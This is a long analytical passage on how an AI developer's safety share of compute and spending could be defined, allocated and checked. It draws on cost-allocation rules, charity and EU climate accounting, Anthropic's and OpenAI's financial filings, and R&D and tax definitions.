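With the stand-alone costs as weights, safety gets 12 × 5/15 = 4 units. If the weights are instead numbers of training examples, and one example in ten concerns safety, safety gets 1.2 units.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, imagines that the purposes join the project one at a time and charges each for the cost it adds. It then averages over every possible order. *Aggregation-Based Datacenter Energy Management in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, which applies the rule to data centres, gives the general formula. That 2017 paper defines the charge to purpose i among N purposes as

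Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [C(S and i) − C(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that excludes i, and |S| is the size of the group. With two purposes there are only two orders. Safety adds 5 units if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3.5.

The table adds each result to the 8 units of other safety work.

| Rule | Safety's part of the 12 units | Safety share of all compute |
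|---|---|---|
| Proportional to training examples | 1.2 | 9.2% |
| Incremental cost | 2 | 10% |
| Shapley value | 3.5 | 11.5% |
| Proportional to stand-alone costs | 4 | 12% |
| Stand-alone cost | 5 | 13% |

Some of these answers are easier to defend than others. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) compares ways for towns to divide the cost of a shared water supply, starting from two principles: no participant should pay more than it would pay alone, and none should pay less than the cost of including it. By these principles, safety's part of the training run should be between 2 and 5 units. Counting half the run (6 units) or all of it (12) is above that range, and dividing by training examples (1.2) is below it. Knowing the three costs therefore narrows the range for the company's safety share from 8–20 percent to 10–13 percent.

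A town has reason to insist on the first principle, since it can leave and build its own waterworks. A developer, by contrast, may want to charge as much as possible to safety, so the stand-alone cost is useful as a limit on exaggeration.

The weakness of this limit is that nobody trains a commercial model for safety alone, so the 5 units would depend heavily on what model the developer imagined. A model that refuses every request is cheap to train and does no harm, but it isn't the safe model anyone wants. The incremental cost is easier to estimate, because the developer can ask what the run would have cost without the safety data and the related tests. It also comes closest to what the company gave up for safety. Its drawback is that it treats usefulness as the original purpose, so product work bears its full stand-alone cost of 10 units and safety gets the whole saving of 3 units.

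### What happens when people use these rules

Young and colleagues tried seven rules on a real water project in southern Sweden. They divided 18 municipalities into six groups that would share a cost of 83.82 million kronor. The group that included Malmö could have supplied itself for 20.81 million. Its share was 34.22 million when the cost was divided by population, and 28.48 million when it was divided by growth in demand. With the other five rules, which all took account of what the groups would pay under other arrangements, its share was between 16.66 and 18.82 million. The group's share therefore depended far more on whether a rule took account of those alternatives than on which of the five was used.

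The more elaborate rules also have problems. A method long used for American reservoirs first charges each participant its incremental cost, then divides the remainder according to how much more each would be willing to pay. With only two purposes, as in the training run, this gives the same 3.5 units as the Shapley value, provided each purpose is worth at least its stand-alone cost. With more participants, one participant's charge can fall when the total cost rises. When Young and colleagues added a cost overrun of 4 million kronor to the Swedish project, the method charged one group 160,000 kronor less. An AI developer using it for a run with more than two purposes could overspend on the run and report less safety work as a result.

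Young and colleagues conclude that no single method is best. The Swedish planners divided the costs by population, perhaps because population figures are harder to dispute than estimates of future costs and demand. Training examples have a similar appeal for an auditor, who can count them. But a developer can produce thousands of short safety examples far more easily than a town can add residents to change its water bill.

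American charities face an incentive closer to a developer's. Rating agencies and donors look at the percentage of expenses that goes to a charity's mission, so charities gain by classifying fundraising as mission work. The Journal of Accountancy's *How NFPs should allocate joint costs* (2014) explains that a charity can divide the shared costs of an activity that does both only if the activity passes tests of purpose, audience and content. For example, a charity that fights drug abuse can divide the shared costs of a letter containing advice and a request for money if it sends the letter to the parents of all junior high school students. It has to count the whole cost as fundraising if the same letter goes to a list of past donors.

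Under an equivalent rule, a developer would count shared post-training as product work until it had shown a specific safety purpose. Charities must also separate the costs that clearly belong to one category. For example, the wages of the person who writes the health advice are a mission cost, and only the postage is shared. In a training run, generating examples of dangerous requests would be a direct safety cost, and the developer would divide only the cost of training on all the examples together. Charities that divide costs must disclose the total they divided and how much went to each category.

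US rules for federal grants allow more discretion. Under the eCFR's *Cost Principles*, recipients must divide a shared cost according to the benefit to each project if they can determine the proportions without undue effort. If the work is too interrelated for that, they may use "any reasonable documented basis". Most post-training would probably fall under the second rule. The rules also require recipients to treat similar costs consistently, which would at least prevent a developer from using incremental cost for one run and stand-alone cost for the next.

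### A public share that fell on recount

The European Union promised to spend at least 20 percent of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action, and the European Commission reported that it had spent 20.1 percent, or €216 billion. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) puts the share at around 13 percent. The auditors estimate that the Commission overstated the total by at least €72 billion, though they call their calculations indicative.

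For mixed spending, the Commission counted 100 percent of a budget item that contributed significantly to climate goals, 40 percent of one that contributed moderately, and none of any other item. At the 40 percent rate, safety would get 4.8 of the invented training run's 12 units, which is just within the defensible range. Deciding which rate a project deserves is difficult. The Commission counted rail projects at 100 percent under one fund and similar projects at 40 percent under another. Using the lower rate for both would have cut the total by €9.2 billion.

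A low rate can also produce a large sum when it is applied to a big budget. The Commission counted 8 percent of one category of farm payments as climate spending, which came to €17.5 billion, and the auditors judged the actual contribution negligible. The invented developer has 48 units of capability research and training apart from the shared post-training. If it counted 5 percent of this as safety work on the grounds that its engineers always keep safety in mind, it would add 2.4 units to its safety total, almost as much as its entire alignment and interpretability programme.

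The Commission also mixed planned, committed and spent money. One infrastructure programme had spent only 41 percent of its budget by the end of 2020. The equivalent for compute is the difference between the chips a developer has assigned to a team and the chip-hours the team has used. An approved allocation may also be of little use if the chips are unavailable when researchers need them, and Fortune's sources said OpenAI repeatedly refused the Superalignment team's requests.

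### Two developers, ranked three ways

Changing the unit can reverse a comparison between companies even when both use the same definition of safety. Suppose two developers each spend $900 million on 100 units of compute and $300 million on salaries for 1,000 employees. Developer A gives its safety researchers many older chips that cost half the company's average per hour. Developer B employs more safety researchers but gives them fewer chips, at the company's average hourly cost. Safety staff at both companies earn the average salary.

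| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety compute | 8 units | 5 units |
| Cost of safety compute | $36 million | $45 million |
| Safety staff | 40 | 100 |
| Cost of safety staff | $12 million | $30 million |
| Share of chip-hours | 8% | 5% |
| Share of headcount | 4% | 10% |
| Share of money | 4% | 6.25% |

Developer A leads on chip-hours, and Developer B leads on staff and money. If A's accountants charged its safety team the company's average price for compute, the team would appear to cost $84 million, or 7 percent of the total. A would then lead on money too, with no change to the old chips its researchers use.

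Measuring in money combines staff and compute in one figure, but a developer has to choose the internal prices. *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (2024) describes how Google divides the power use and carbon emissions of its data centres among internal groups. Google does this from records of the resources each group used, except for smaller shared services, where it lacks such records and uses net internal costs instead. A large company can evidently attribute much of its computing to particular groups, but this doesn't show which of a group's projects serve safety.

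### Idle and low-priority chips

Two teams can also get very different value from the same number of hours on identical chips. A researcher who can start an experiment at once may run several versions in a day, each based on the last result, while one who has to wait for spare chips may run only one, and may lose the chips halfway through when a product team needs them.

The price list in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a rough idea of what priority is worth. For a million tokens of output from the same model, customers pay $50 at the standard rate, $25 through the Batch and Flex services, and $100 in fast mode. These are selling prices for running a finished model, so they don't measure what a chip-hour is worth to OpenAI's own researchers. If the invented developer's 3 units of alignment and interpretability research all ran at low priority and were counted at half value, their share would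 fall from 3 percent to about 1.5 percent.

The share also depends on how the developer counts idle chips, which still cost money. *FaasMeter* (2024), a method for measuring the energy use of small programs on a shared server, divides the server's idle power evenly among the programs. Suppose the developer has 20 units of idle compute on top of the 100 it uses. Dividing them evenly among its five activities (customers, capability work, alignment and interpretability, evaluations and internal agents) would add 4 units to each. Alignment and interpretability would then have 7 units out of 120, raising its share from 3 percent to 5.8 percent with no extra work. Dividing the idle units in proportion to use would leave the share at 3 percent, and adding them only to the denominator would reduce it to 2.5 percent. *FaasMeter* acknowledges that charging for idle resources may seem unfair and reports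 that part separately, as a developer could.

### Which choices matter most

For the invented developer, the most important choice is how to treat shared training. Without any cost information, that choice can move the safety share by 12 percentage points, more than evaluations, safeguards and monitoring combined. Estimates of the incremental and stand-alone costs reduce that to 3 points, so obtaining those estimates matters more than agreeing on the ideal formula. The ranking of these choices could differ at another company. If most of a developer's compute serves customers, the denominator may matter more, and if its safety team mostly reads and reasons, the choice between counting chips and counting staff may matter most.

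A developer in this position could report 5 percent of its compute for dedicated research and evaluations, 3 percent for safeguards and monitoring, and 2 to 5 percent for shared training, for a total of 10 to 13 percent, and give the rule behind each figure. Readers who think monitoring is an ordinary business cost could subtract it, and others could calculate the share of non-customer compute. If the developer reported only "12 percent", readers could do neither, and they couldn't distinguish this developer from a company that uses 12 percent of its compute for dedicated alignment research, four times what this developer uses for alignment and interpretability.

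"Between 3 and 20 percent" would be accurate here, but readers would learn little from it without knowing the counting rules behind each end, and a developer could easily point to the upper end in public. The developer also needs to keep the rules the same from year to year, or recalculate earlier years when it changes them. When the European Commission applied new rates to the infrastructure programme's past projects, the programme's climate contribution rose by 91 percent, from €11 billion to €21 billion, without any change in what it had funded.

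## What do company accounts show, and what do they leave out?

Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must file a registration statement with its accounts and a description of its business and risks. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026. It would be the first stand-alone frontier developer to list its shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. The filing gives readers a much firmer figure for total spending, which they can use to check claims about safety's share, but it is less helpful for working out how much of that total goes to safety.

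*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amendment of 2 November added third-quarter results. Anthropic priced the shares at $83 on 18 November, the day the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) declared the registration effective (Anthropic, 2026). The declaration allowed the sale to go ahead, but the SEC does not vouch for the numbers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

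### Anthropic's compute bill

The table separates the figures Anthropic filed from the estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Filed |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filed |
| Cost of revenue (serving customers) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filed |
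| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Estimate |

Subtracting the cost of revenue and the estimate for free access from the compute bill leaves $5.93 billion. This is a minimum because the cost of revenue may include things other than compute. If $0.4 billion of it was spent on customer support, for example, the remainder would be $6.33 billion. The remainder also includes internal use that isn't AI R&D, such as Claude drafting a contract for Anthropic's own lawyers.

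Tom's Hardware groups Anthropic's main costs into cost of revenue, R&D, and sales and marketing. R&D is mostly compute for training, research into new models, and internal use. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*, a finance newsletter's reading of the filing, also places model development in R&D. According to the newsletter, models released in the six months to September brought in over 80 percent of third-quarter revenue, so Anthropic has to keep developing models to sustain its sales. It estimates that if half of R&D were counted as cost of revenue, Anthropic would have had about 55.5 percent of its first-half revenue left after those costs, compared with the 85 percent in its accounts.

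That calculation implies total R&D of about $9.7 billion for the half-year. The third of R&D that Bengio and colleagues want for safety and ethical use would have been about $3.2 billion. But if much of R&D goes into replacing models that are a few months old, that third is calculated partly on spending a developer needs to stay in business.

Safety work could appear in all three expense lines. Alignment research would normally be R&D. Classifiers that screen paying customers' conversations are part of serving them, so they probably belong in the cost of revenue. When the same classifiers screen free users, they may be a sales and marketing cost, if that is where Anthropic records free access. A developer could therefore triple its spending on safeguards without changing its R&D expense.

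Tom's Hardware gives no figure for safety in its breakdown. This is only weak evidence that the rest of the 335-page document lacks one, since a reporter writing about hardware costs has little reason to look for it. The amendment does mention safety as a risk to the business. Rijo reports new wording on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing severe risks. It says the company may "imminently" meet the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Investors can learn from this that extra safety rules may soon apply, but not what they would cost.

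The intended audience may also affect how much a company says about safety costs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is one reader's interpretation, but a company does have reason to sound ordinary to investors and to emphasise safety to policymakers and recruits. A safety figure that Anthropic also gave to investors would be more credible than one it gave only in a blog post.

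### What would 6 percent cost?

If safety's share of R&D compute was about 6 percent, Anthropic's July figure, then safety accounted for about $360 million of the $5.93 billion in the first half of the year. That would be 4 percent of all compute and infrastructure costs, or about 2 percent of the company's $17 billion in total operating costs.

The estimate could easily be far off. The July figure covers a single week, after the half-year ended, and the $5.93 billion includes internal use that may be unrelated to R&D. The estimate also leaves out salaries and any safeguards on customer traffic. It assumes that safety researchers use chips of average cost, which is risky given what happened in the third quarter.

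CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives compute and infrastructure costs of $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting first-half costs leaves almost $9.9 billion for the third quarter, more than the previous two quarters combined. About $5 billion of this was for compute that Anthropic rented under short-term commitments, which it says costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

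If the short-term compute cost twice as much per chip-hour, it would supply about a third of the quarter's chip-hours for half the money. A safety team that used 6 percent of all chip-hours would then account for 4.5 percent of the compute bill if it used only the cheaper chips, 9 percent if it used only the more expensive ones, and 6 percent if the accountants charged every team the average price. A company could also report a large increase in safety spending for such a quarter even if its researchers had gained no extra chips.

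Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware reports that the company does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Anthropic must have some internal method, because it could not otherwise calculate its cost of revenue. Dividing research compute between safety and other purposes would require similar but more detailed records, and judging by the July figure, Anthropic already seems to have something like them. This division is harder because an experiment is identified only by whatever description the researchers gave it, whereas a customer's request is tied to an account and usually a bill.

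The accounts are more useful for showing how widely interpretations of a vague promise could differ. By early November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. If it now promised 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date", the wording OpenAI used in 2023, that could mean about $2 billion, based on its third-quarter compute bill, or $179 billion, based on everything it has signed for. Only about half of those commitments fall due before the end of 2030.

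Even a precisely stated cost can be hard to classify. Anthropic's third-quarter results include $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation matching programme, more than five times the estimate of its safety compute for the first half. Some of those donations might count as safety spending if they support AI safety research, but a reader cannot tell from the total who received the money or how they used it.

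### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has also prepared a confidential filing, and its chief executive has said it will not list in 2026. Its audited 2025 accounts are known publicly through reporting by the journalist Ed Zitron, which the Financial Times verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* collects OpenAI's main figures: revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. After accounting charges, largely for changes in the value of securities, the net loss was $60.4 billion.

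Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, a major supplier of compute to OpenAI and one of its investors. Readers can see from this who received the money, but not what OpenAI used the chips for. Other companies' filings about Anthropic have the same limit. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 documents filed with the SEC between January and mid-July 2026 that name Anthropic, most of them from investment funds. SpaceX's prospectus, one of the more informative, records a contract worth $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. An outsider can use such documents to check a developer's total compute bill.

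Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts also differ in which compute they count as their own. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft sell access to the developers' models and run them on the providers' chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic books all the revenue from these sales, pays for the compute, and records the provider's cut as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20 percent of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. The difference matters because such partnerships brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

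Epoch AI thinks Microsoft may have run OpenAI's models on up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI had in its own fleet. If OpenAI had used 5 percent of its own compute for safety, adding that much of Microsoft's compute to the total would have lowered the share to 4 percent. The extra compute could fairly be included because it earned OpenAI money, or left out because OpenAI probably could not have moved those chips to research.

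### How outsiders divide a compute bill

Accounts have helped outsiders to divide research spending further, though not between safety and capabilities. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed what they spent on R&D compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Researchers at Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, combined these figures with estimates of what it cost to train each company's released models. They converted the number of arithmetic operations in a training run into money with the formula

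cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. For pretraining, Denain and Wu assume utilisation of roughly 15 to 35 percent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. A run at 15 percent utilisation and $3.00 per chip-hour costs 4.7 times as much as the same run at 35 percent and $1.50, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to see how much the result could vary.

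The central estimates for final training runs are 12.3 percent of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a single model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the estimate falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 percent. This lower estimate is probably too low because the spending total still includes MiniMax's research on Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers fees to outside compute providers but not the cost of hardware the company owns.

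Any compute for safety research was probably in the spending that remains after subtracting the final runs. An outsider can estimate the cost of a final run because the company releases the model and often describes its size and training data. Alignment projects usually produce a paper, which may not mention chip-hours, and an unsuccessful project may produce nothing public. So Epoch AI's method cannot easily separate safety from other research.

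Denain and Wu also caution that they measured spending, not computing operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because researchers lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If safety research took 6 percent of the spending but used its chips half as efficiently as everything else, it would account for only about 3 percent of the operations.

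Epoch AI's estimates of the total number of chips are also uncertain. Based on OpenAI's disclosed electrical power, it estimates that the company had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. An estimate based on reported cloud spending is close, at 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the estimates are further apart, at 384,000 based on power and 506,000 based on spending. A safety team with 20,000 H100-equivalents at that time would have had 5.2 percent of the total by the first estimate and 4 percent by the second.

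Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Anthropic reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much data centre capacity as OpenAI at the end of that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, or OpenAI may have misjudged Anthropic's capacity. If both companies used the same number of chips for safety work, Anthropic's share could look much larger relative to OpenAI's when measured against spending than when measured against capacity.

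### What a financial audit covers

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements are fair in all material respects under the accounting rules. "Material" means large or important enough to influence a reasonable investor. For compute, an auditor might compare the recorded expense with contracts and suppliers' invoices, check that it belongs to the right period, and test how the company divides it between expense lines.

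How a company divides its costs between cost of revenue and R&D can easily be material to investors. If Anthropic had moved $500 million from cost of revenue to R&D in the first half of 2026, the share of revenue left after subtracting cost of revenue would have risen from about 85 to 88 percent, and investors might have paid more for its shares. An auditor therefore has good reason to check whether a cost belongs in cost of revenue or R&D.

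An auditor normally has no reason to check whether research was safety research. Chip time for interpretability and for improving a model's coding are both normally R&D expenses. If Anthropic called $300 million of coding research "alignment", its R&D expense, its net loss and the auditor's opinion would all stay the same. Accounting rules define what can be counted as R&D, but they don't divide it by purpose. The auditor would have to check how the company separated safety from other research only if a safety figure appeared in the audited statements or their notes. A clean audit doesn't cover a safety percentage that the company publishes in a blog post.

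Rijo notes that the interim statements in Anthropic's amendment, which run to 30 September 2026, are unaudited. That period includes the first half, so the $8.95 billion compute bill for those six months is unaudited too. Anthropic can still face legal liability for misstating the figure, which makes it more trustworthy than an anonymous leak.

Auditors of large listed companies have to describe "critical audit matters", the areas where they found it hardest to reach a judgement. According to Cape Fear Advisors, these first appear in a newly listed company's annual report, not in its registration statement. Writing before the filing, it expected the hardest questions at a frontier developer to concern revenue, long leases and the value of complicated securities. The nine-month accounts support the last of these predictions. CNN Chile reports that changes in the value of convertible notes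 and similar instruments account for $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss. An auditor examining an item that large is unlikely to spend much time on whether a $360 million research programme is correctly labelled.

### What will new disclosure rules add?

Two recent rules from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets accounting standards for American companies, require companies to give more detail about their expenses.

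Accounting Standards Update 2023-07 concerns segments, the parts of a business that management reviews separately. It applies to financial years beginning after 15 December 2023 and covers companies with only one segment. A company must disclose each significant expense that it regularly reports to its "chief operating decision maker", usually the chief executive, and includes in the segment's profit or loss.

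In principle, this rule could lead a company to report safety spending separately. If Anthropic's chief executive regularly received a safety cost in dollars, and the cost was significant and part of the segment's results, the company would have to disclose it. A percentage might be enough if the dollar amount were easy to work out from it. But the rule is based on the reports management already uses and does not require new ones. A developer that tracked safety only in chip-hours, or sent its chief executive a single total for R&D, would have nothing further to disclose. If two developers did report safety costs, each would use its own definition.

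The other rule, Accounting Standards Update 2024-03, requires public companies to break down their main expense lines in a note to the accounts. It takes effect for financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, and for quarterly reports a year later. A company that uses the calendar year, as Anthropic's quarters suggest it does, will publish its first breakdown in early 2028, in its annual report for 2027.

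The required categories include employee pay, purchases of inventory, depreciation of equipment, and amortisation (the gradual write-off of assets such as patents). They group spending by what the company bought rather than why, so an alignment researcher's salary is counted in employee pay along with that of an engineer who makes the next model faster. Rented cloud computing does not fit neatly into any of these categories, so much of a frontier developer's largest expense may end up in a remainder that the company only has to describe in words.

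The breakdown could still help readers assess claims about staff. If a developer's R&D payroll for 2027 were $4 billion, and the company said that $200 million of it went to safety researchers, readers could calculate that those researchers received 5 percent of R&D pay. The $4 billion would be audited, but readers would have to take the company's word for the $200 million.

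## Can research accounting rules define AI safety work?

A developer that wanted to publish a checkable figure for its safety work would first need to define that work, and it could borrow from existing rules. Statisticians, accountants and tax authorities have long had to decide which work is research, and aid agencies have had to decide which projects are meant to help the climate. Their rules weren't written for AI safety, but some transfer well, especially those that separate research from routine work.

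### What counts as research

The *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) is the international guide to measuring research and development. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes it so that governments can compare their statistics. An activity counts as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

For a business, "novel" means the findings are new to the company and not already in use in its industry. "Creative" means the work rests on original ideas and goes beyond routine changes to a product. "Uncertain" means nobody can be sure at the start what the result will be, or how much time and money it will take. "Systematic" means the work has a plan, a budget, and records of its process and outcome. The last criterion is that other researchers could use or repeat the results. A company can meet it without publishing its findings,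 as long as it records them for its own researchers.

Failed projects count too, so an alignment project that finds nothing is still R&D. But the novelty criterion excludes some safety work. A developer that copies a method its rivals already use to detect deception in their models is not doing R&D, even if doing so greatly reduces risk.

Much of the manual deals with routine work that resembles research. It does not count a hospital's ordinary blood tests as R&D, but it does count a special programme of blood tests for patients taking a new drug. Routine tests are excluded even when research staff carry them out, while devising a better test is R&D. For an AI developer, designing a test for dangerous capabilities would therefore count as R&D, but running the same test on every new model would not.

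A software project counts as research if it depends on a scientific or technological advance and aims to resolve an uncertainty systematically. New security techniques qualify, but standard encryption, maintenance and routine debugging do not. By this rule, most of the security work that Anthropic described in 2026, such as retiring old infrastructure, would not be research. If a problem found in a product already in use needs new research, that research counts as "feedback R&D".

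These boundaries still need judgement. The OECD concedes that it is difficult to say exactly when work on a military aircraft stops being experimental and becomes preparation for production. For drug trials, it uses the convention that the first three phases can count as R&D, while trials after approval count only if they bring a further scientific or technological advance. AI developers have no such convention for the tests they run before and after releasing a model.

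For expensive projects that are both experiment and product, such as the first of a new line of nuclear power stations, the manual also counts only the additional cost of the experimental part as R&D. Counting only the incremental cost of safety in a shared training run follows the same reasoning. Both methods have the same weakness, because someone has to estimate what the ordinary power station or training run would have cost.

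### Counting part-time work

The manual's main measure of research staff is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is the time people spend on R&D divided by normal full-time hours. An employee who spends 30 percent of the year on research counts as 0.3, and nobody can count as more than one. For a whole organisation, the formula is

FTE = full-time research staff + (hours that others spend on research ÷ standard full-time hours).

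Counting staff in full-time equivalents (FTE) includes safety work spread across a developer's teams without treating every contributor as a full-time safety researcher. Suppose a developer has 40 full-time safety researchers and 1,000 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety research. The engineers add 100 FTE, for a total of 140. Counting only full-time specialists would give 40, and counting everyone involved would give 1,040.

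The OECD also advises statisticians to check whether anyone who spends less than a tenth of the year on research, about 20 working days, makes a significant contribution. A developer following this advice could not simply add up the few days a year that each employee spends thinking about safety.

Support staff count only if they serve research directly. This includes an accountant who works for a single research team, but not a central accounting department that handles many teams' budgets. Similarly, an engineer who maintains a cluster for alignment researchers would count, but one who maintains the whole company's network would not.

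The formula needs reliable records of hours worked, which many software companies may not keep. If managers estimate the hours at the end of the year instead, they will already know which result the company would like to publish, and this could bias their estimates.

### Whose objective decides?

The five criteria do not depend on what research is for. The manual covers purpose separately, in its rules for government research budgets. Those rules use 14 categories, such as health, energy and defence, but none for AI safety.

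The OECD recommends classifying budgets by their primary objective. It uses the funder's objective and warns that researchers may see the aims of their work quite differently. One of the manual's examples is a military project to develop fuel cells for remote and hostile places. The technical content concerns energy, but the defence ministry pays for the project, and its primary objective is defence.

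Inside a developer, the funder is whoever approves the staff and compute. If a researcher proposes a project to reduce risk and an executive funds it to get a better chatbot, this rule would classify the project by the executive's purpose. That is sensible for a safety share, which is supposed to show how the company chose to use its resources.

A project with several aims is harder to classify. A government may pay for an aircraft mainly for military reasons but also to help exports and civil aviation. It can record all these aims domestically, but in international reports it puts the whole project under the primary one. The hypothetical developer in the earlier example spends 12 units on post-training that serves both usefulness and safety. Under this rule, all 12 would count as either product work or safety work. With 8 units of other safety work, the developer's safety share would be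 either 8 or 20 percent, depending on a single judgement about which aim is primary.

### What financial accounts add

Accounting standards determine whether a company records spending as an expense of the current year or as an asset. The IFRS Foundation's international standard IAS 38 sets out when a company must recognise an intangible asset. According to *IAS 38*, IAS Plus' summary of the standard, companies record all research costs as expenses. They can treat development costs as an asset only after establishing that the result is technically and commercially feasible. They must also intend to finish the asset, be able to do so, and show how it will bring future economic benefits.

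American companies follow a different standard, ASC 730. ACT Wiki's *IAS 38*, a reference page for corporate treasurers, explains that under US rules they expense most research and development (R&D) costs, with limited exceptions that include some software. National statisticians have treated R&D as investment since an international revision in 2008, so the same project can be an expense in a company's accounts and an investment in the national accounts.

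None of these rules separates safety from capability. An early study of deception in models and an early study of a faster model design both count as research costs. IAS 38 does measure how close a project is to making money, but distance from the market is poor evidence of a safety purpose because much capability research is also years from a product.

### What the US research credit adds

The US research credit reduces the tax bills of companies that do certain kinds of research. The rules in eCFR's *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred* amount to four tests. The tax code must treat the spending as research expenditure. The work must seek technological information that would remove an uncertainty. The company must intend to use the information in a new or improved "business component", such as a product, process or software. And substantially all the work must be part of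 a process of experimentation, in which the company evaluates one or more ways to reach a result.

The uncertainty only has to exist for the company. A developer that runs experiments to learn what its rivals already know can qualify for the credit, even though the same work might not meet the Frascati Manual's novelty criterion. The difference makes sense because the manual measures additions to knowledge, while the credit rewards companies for trying to improve their products or processes.

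The experiments must also concern function, performance, reliability or quality, rather than style or taste. In one of the regulation's examples, a company that paints widget samples in several shades of green and asks customers which they prefer is not doing qualified research. Collecting human ratings to give a chatbot a more pleasant tone looks rather similar, while collecting them to reduce factual errors would probably concern performance or quality. The rule can therefore distinguish between two uses of the same training method, but not between safety improvements and other improvements in reliability.

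"Substantially all" means at least 80 percent, measured by cost or another reasonable basis that the company applies consistently. In another example, a carmaker's experiments make up 85 percent of the work on a new model, and the other 15 percent can also qualify if it meets the remaining conditions. An 80 percent rule would be a bad way to calculate a safety share, because a developer with 80 units of safety research could add 20 units of product work to the same projects and report all 100 as safety research, raising the figure by a quarter.

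If a whole product fails the tests, the "shrinking-back" rule lets the company apply them to a smaller part. For example, a motorcycle engine builder's modified engine may not qualify even though its new carburettor does. For a safety share, one could start with a whole post-training run and, if its main purpose is commercial, look for a part with a purpose of its own, such as the examples of dangerous requests and their accompanying tests. The tax rule works only in the company's favour, because it can allow part of a failed claim but cannot remove anything from a successful one. A safety rule would also need to exclude the non-safety parts of work that qualifies as a whole.

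The regulation also covers software that serves both a company's internal administration and its dealings with outsiders. Such mixed software is presumed to be internal, and research on internal software has to meet a stricter standard. The company can first separate any part that serves only outsiders. It can then include 25 percent of the qualifying research costs of the remaining software, if it reasonably expects outsiders to account for at least 10 percent of that software's use. It has to estimate their share by an objective method, such as one based on processing time.

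Suppose a similar rule applied to the invented developer's 12 units of shared training, in which one example in ten concerns safety. The developer could count 25 percent of that training, or 3 units, which would bring its total safety share to 11 percent. The 3 units happen to fall within the range of 2 to 5 that the incremental and stand-alone costs gave, but the 25 percent is a convention and doesn't measure anything. If only 9 percent of the examples concerned safety, the developer could count nothing. Adding a few more would let it count 3 units, so it would have the same incentive to cross a threshold as the Chinese companies that relabelled costs to qualify for a tax cut.

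Two other features of the regulation are more useful. Its default presumption is unfavourable to the company, so a company that can't show what its software is for gains nothing from the ambiguity. The regulation also judges the software's purpose by the company's intent and the facts when development began, and judges later improvements separately if they are made for a different purpose. This second rule would suit a training method that an alignment team develops and that is later used in a commercial model, since the original research would keep its label but the label would not extend to the later product work.

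To support a claim under these tests, a company needs records of what it did not know at the start, which alternatives it considered and how it evaluated them. Such records would be good evidence that an alignment project was research. Showing that it was safety research would also require a record of what risk the researchers hoped to reduce.

### How aid agencies record a climate purpose

Aid statistics offer the closest parallel to the problem of identifying what a project is for. Governments that give aid report each project to the OECD with scores called Rio markers, named after the United Nations conventions on climate change, biodiversity and desertification. The OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a handbook for the officials who report the data, explains how to score a project.

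A project scores 2, or "principal", if the donor would not have funded it without its climate aim. It scores 1, or "significant", if it has another main purpose but the donor designed or adjusted it to help the climate as well. It scores 0 if it has no real climate aim, and the score is left blank if nobody has assessed the project. A blank would also be useful for AI safety work, because a developer could not report a project it had never examined as either having a safety purpose or lacking one.

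Officials judge a project's aim from the documents that form the basis for the funding decision, and good side effects do not count. For example, a project that helps hospitals treat diseases spread by water and insects can receive the marker for adapting to climate change only if those documents show that it was designed to respond to the greater spread of such diseases under climate change.

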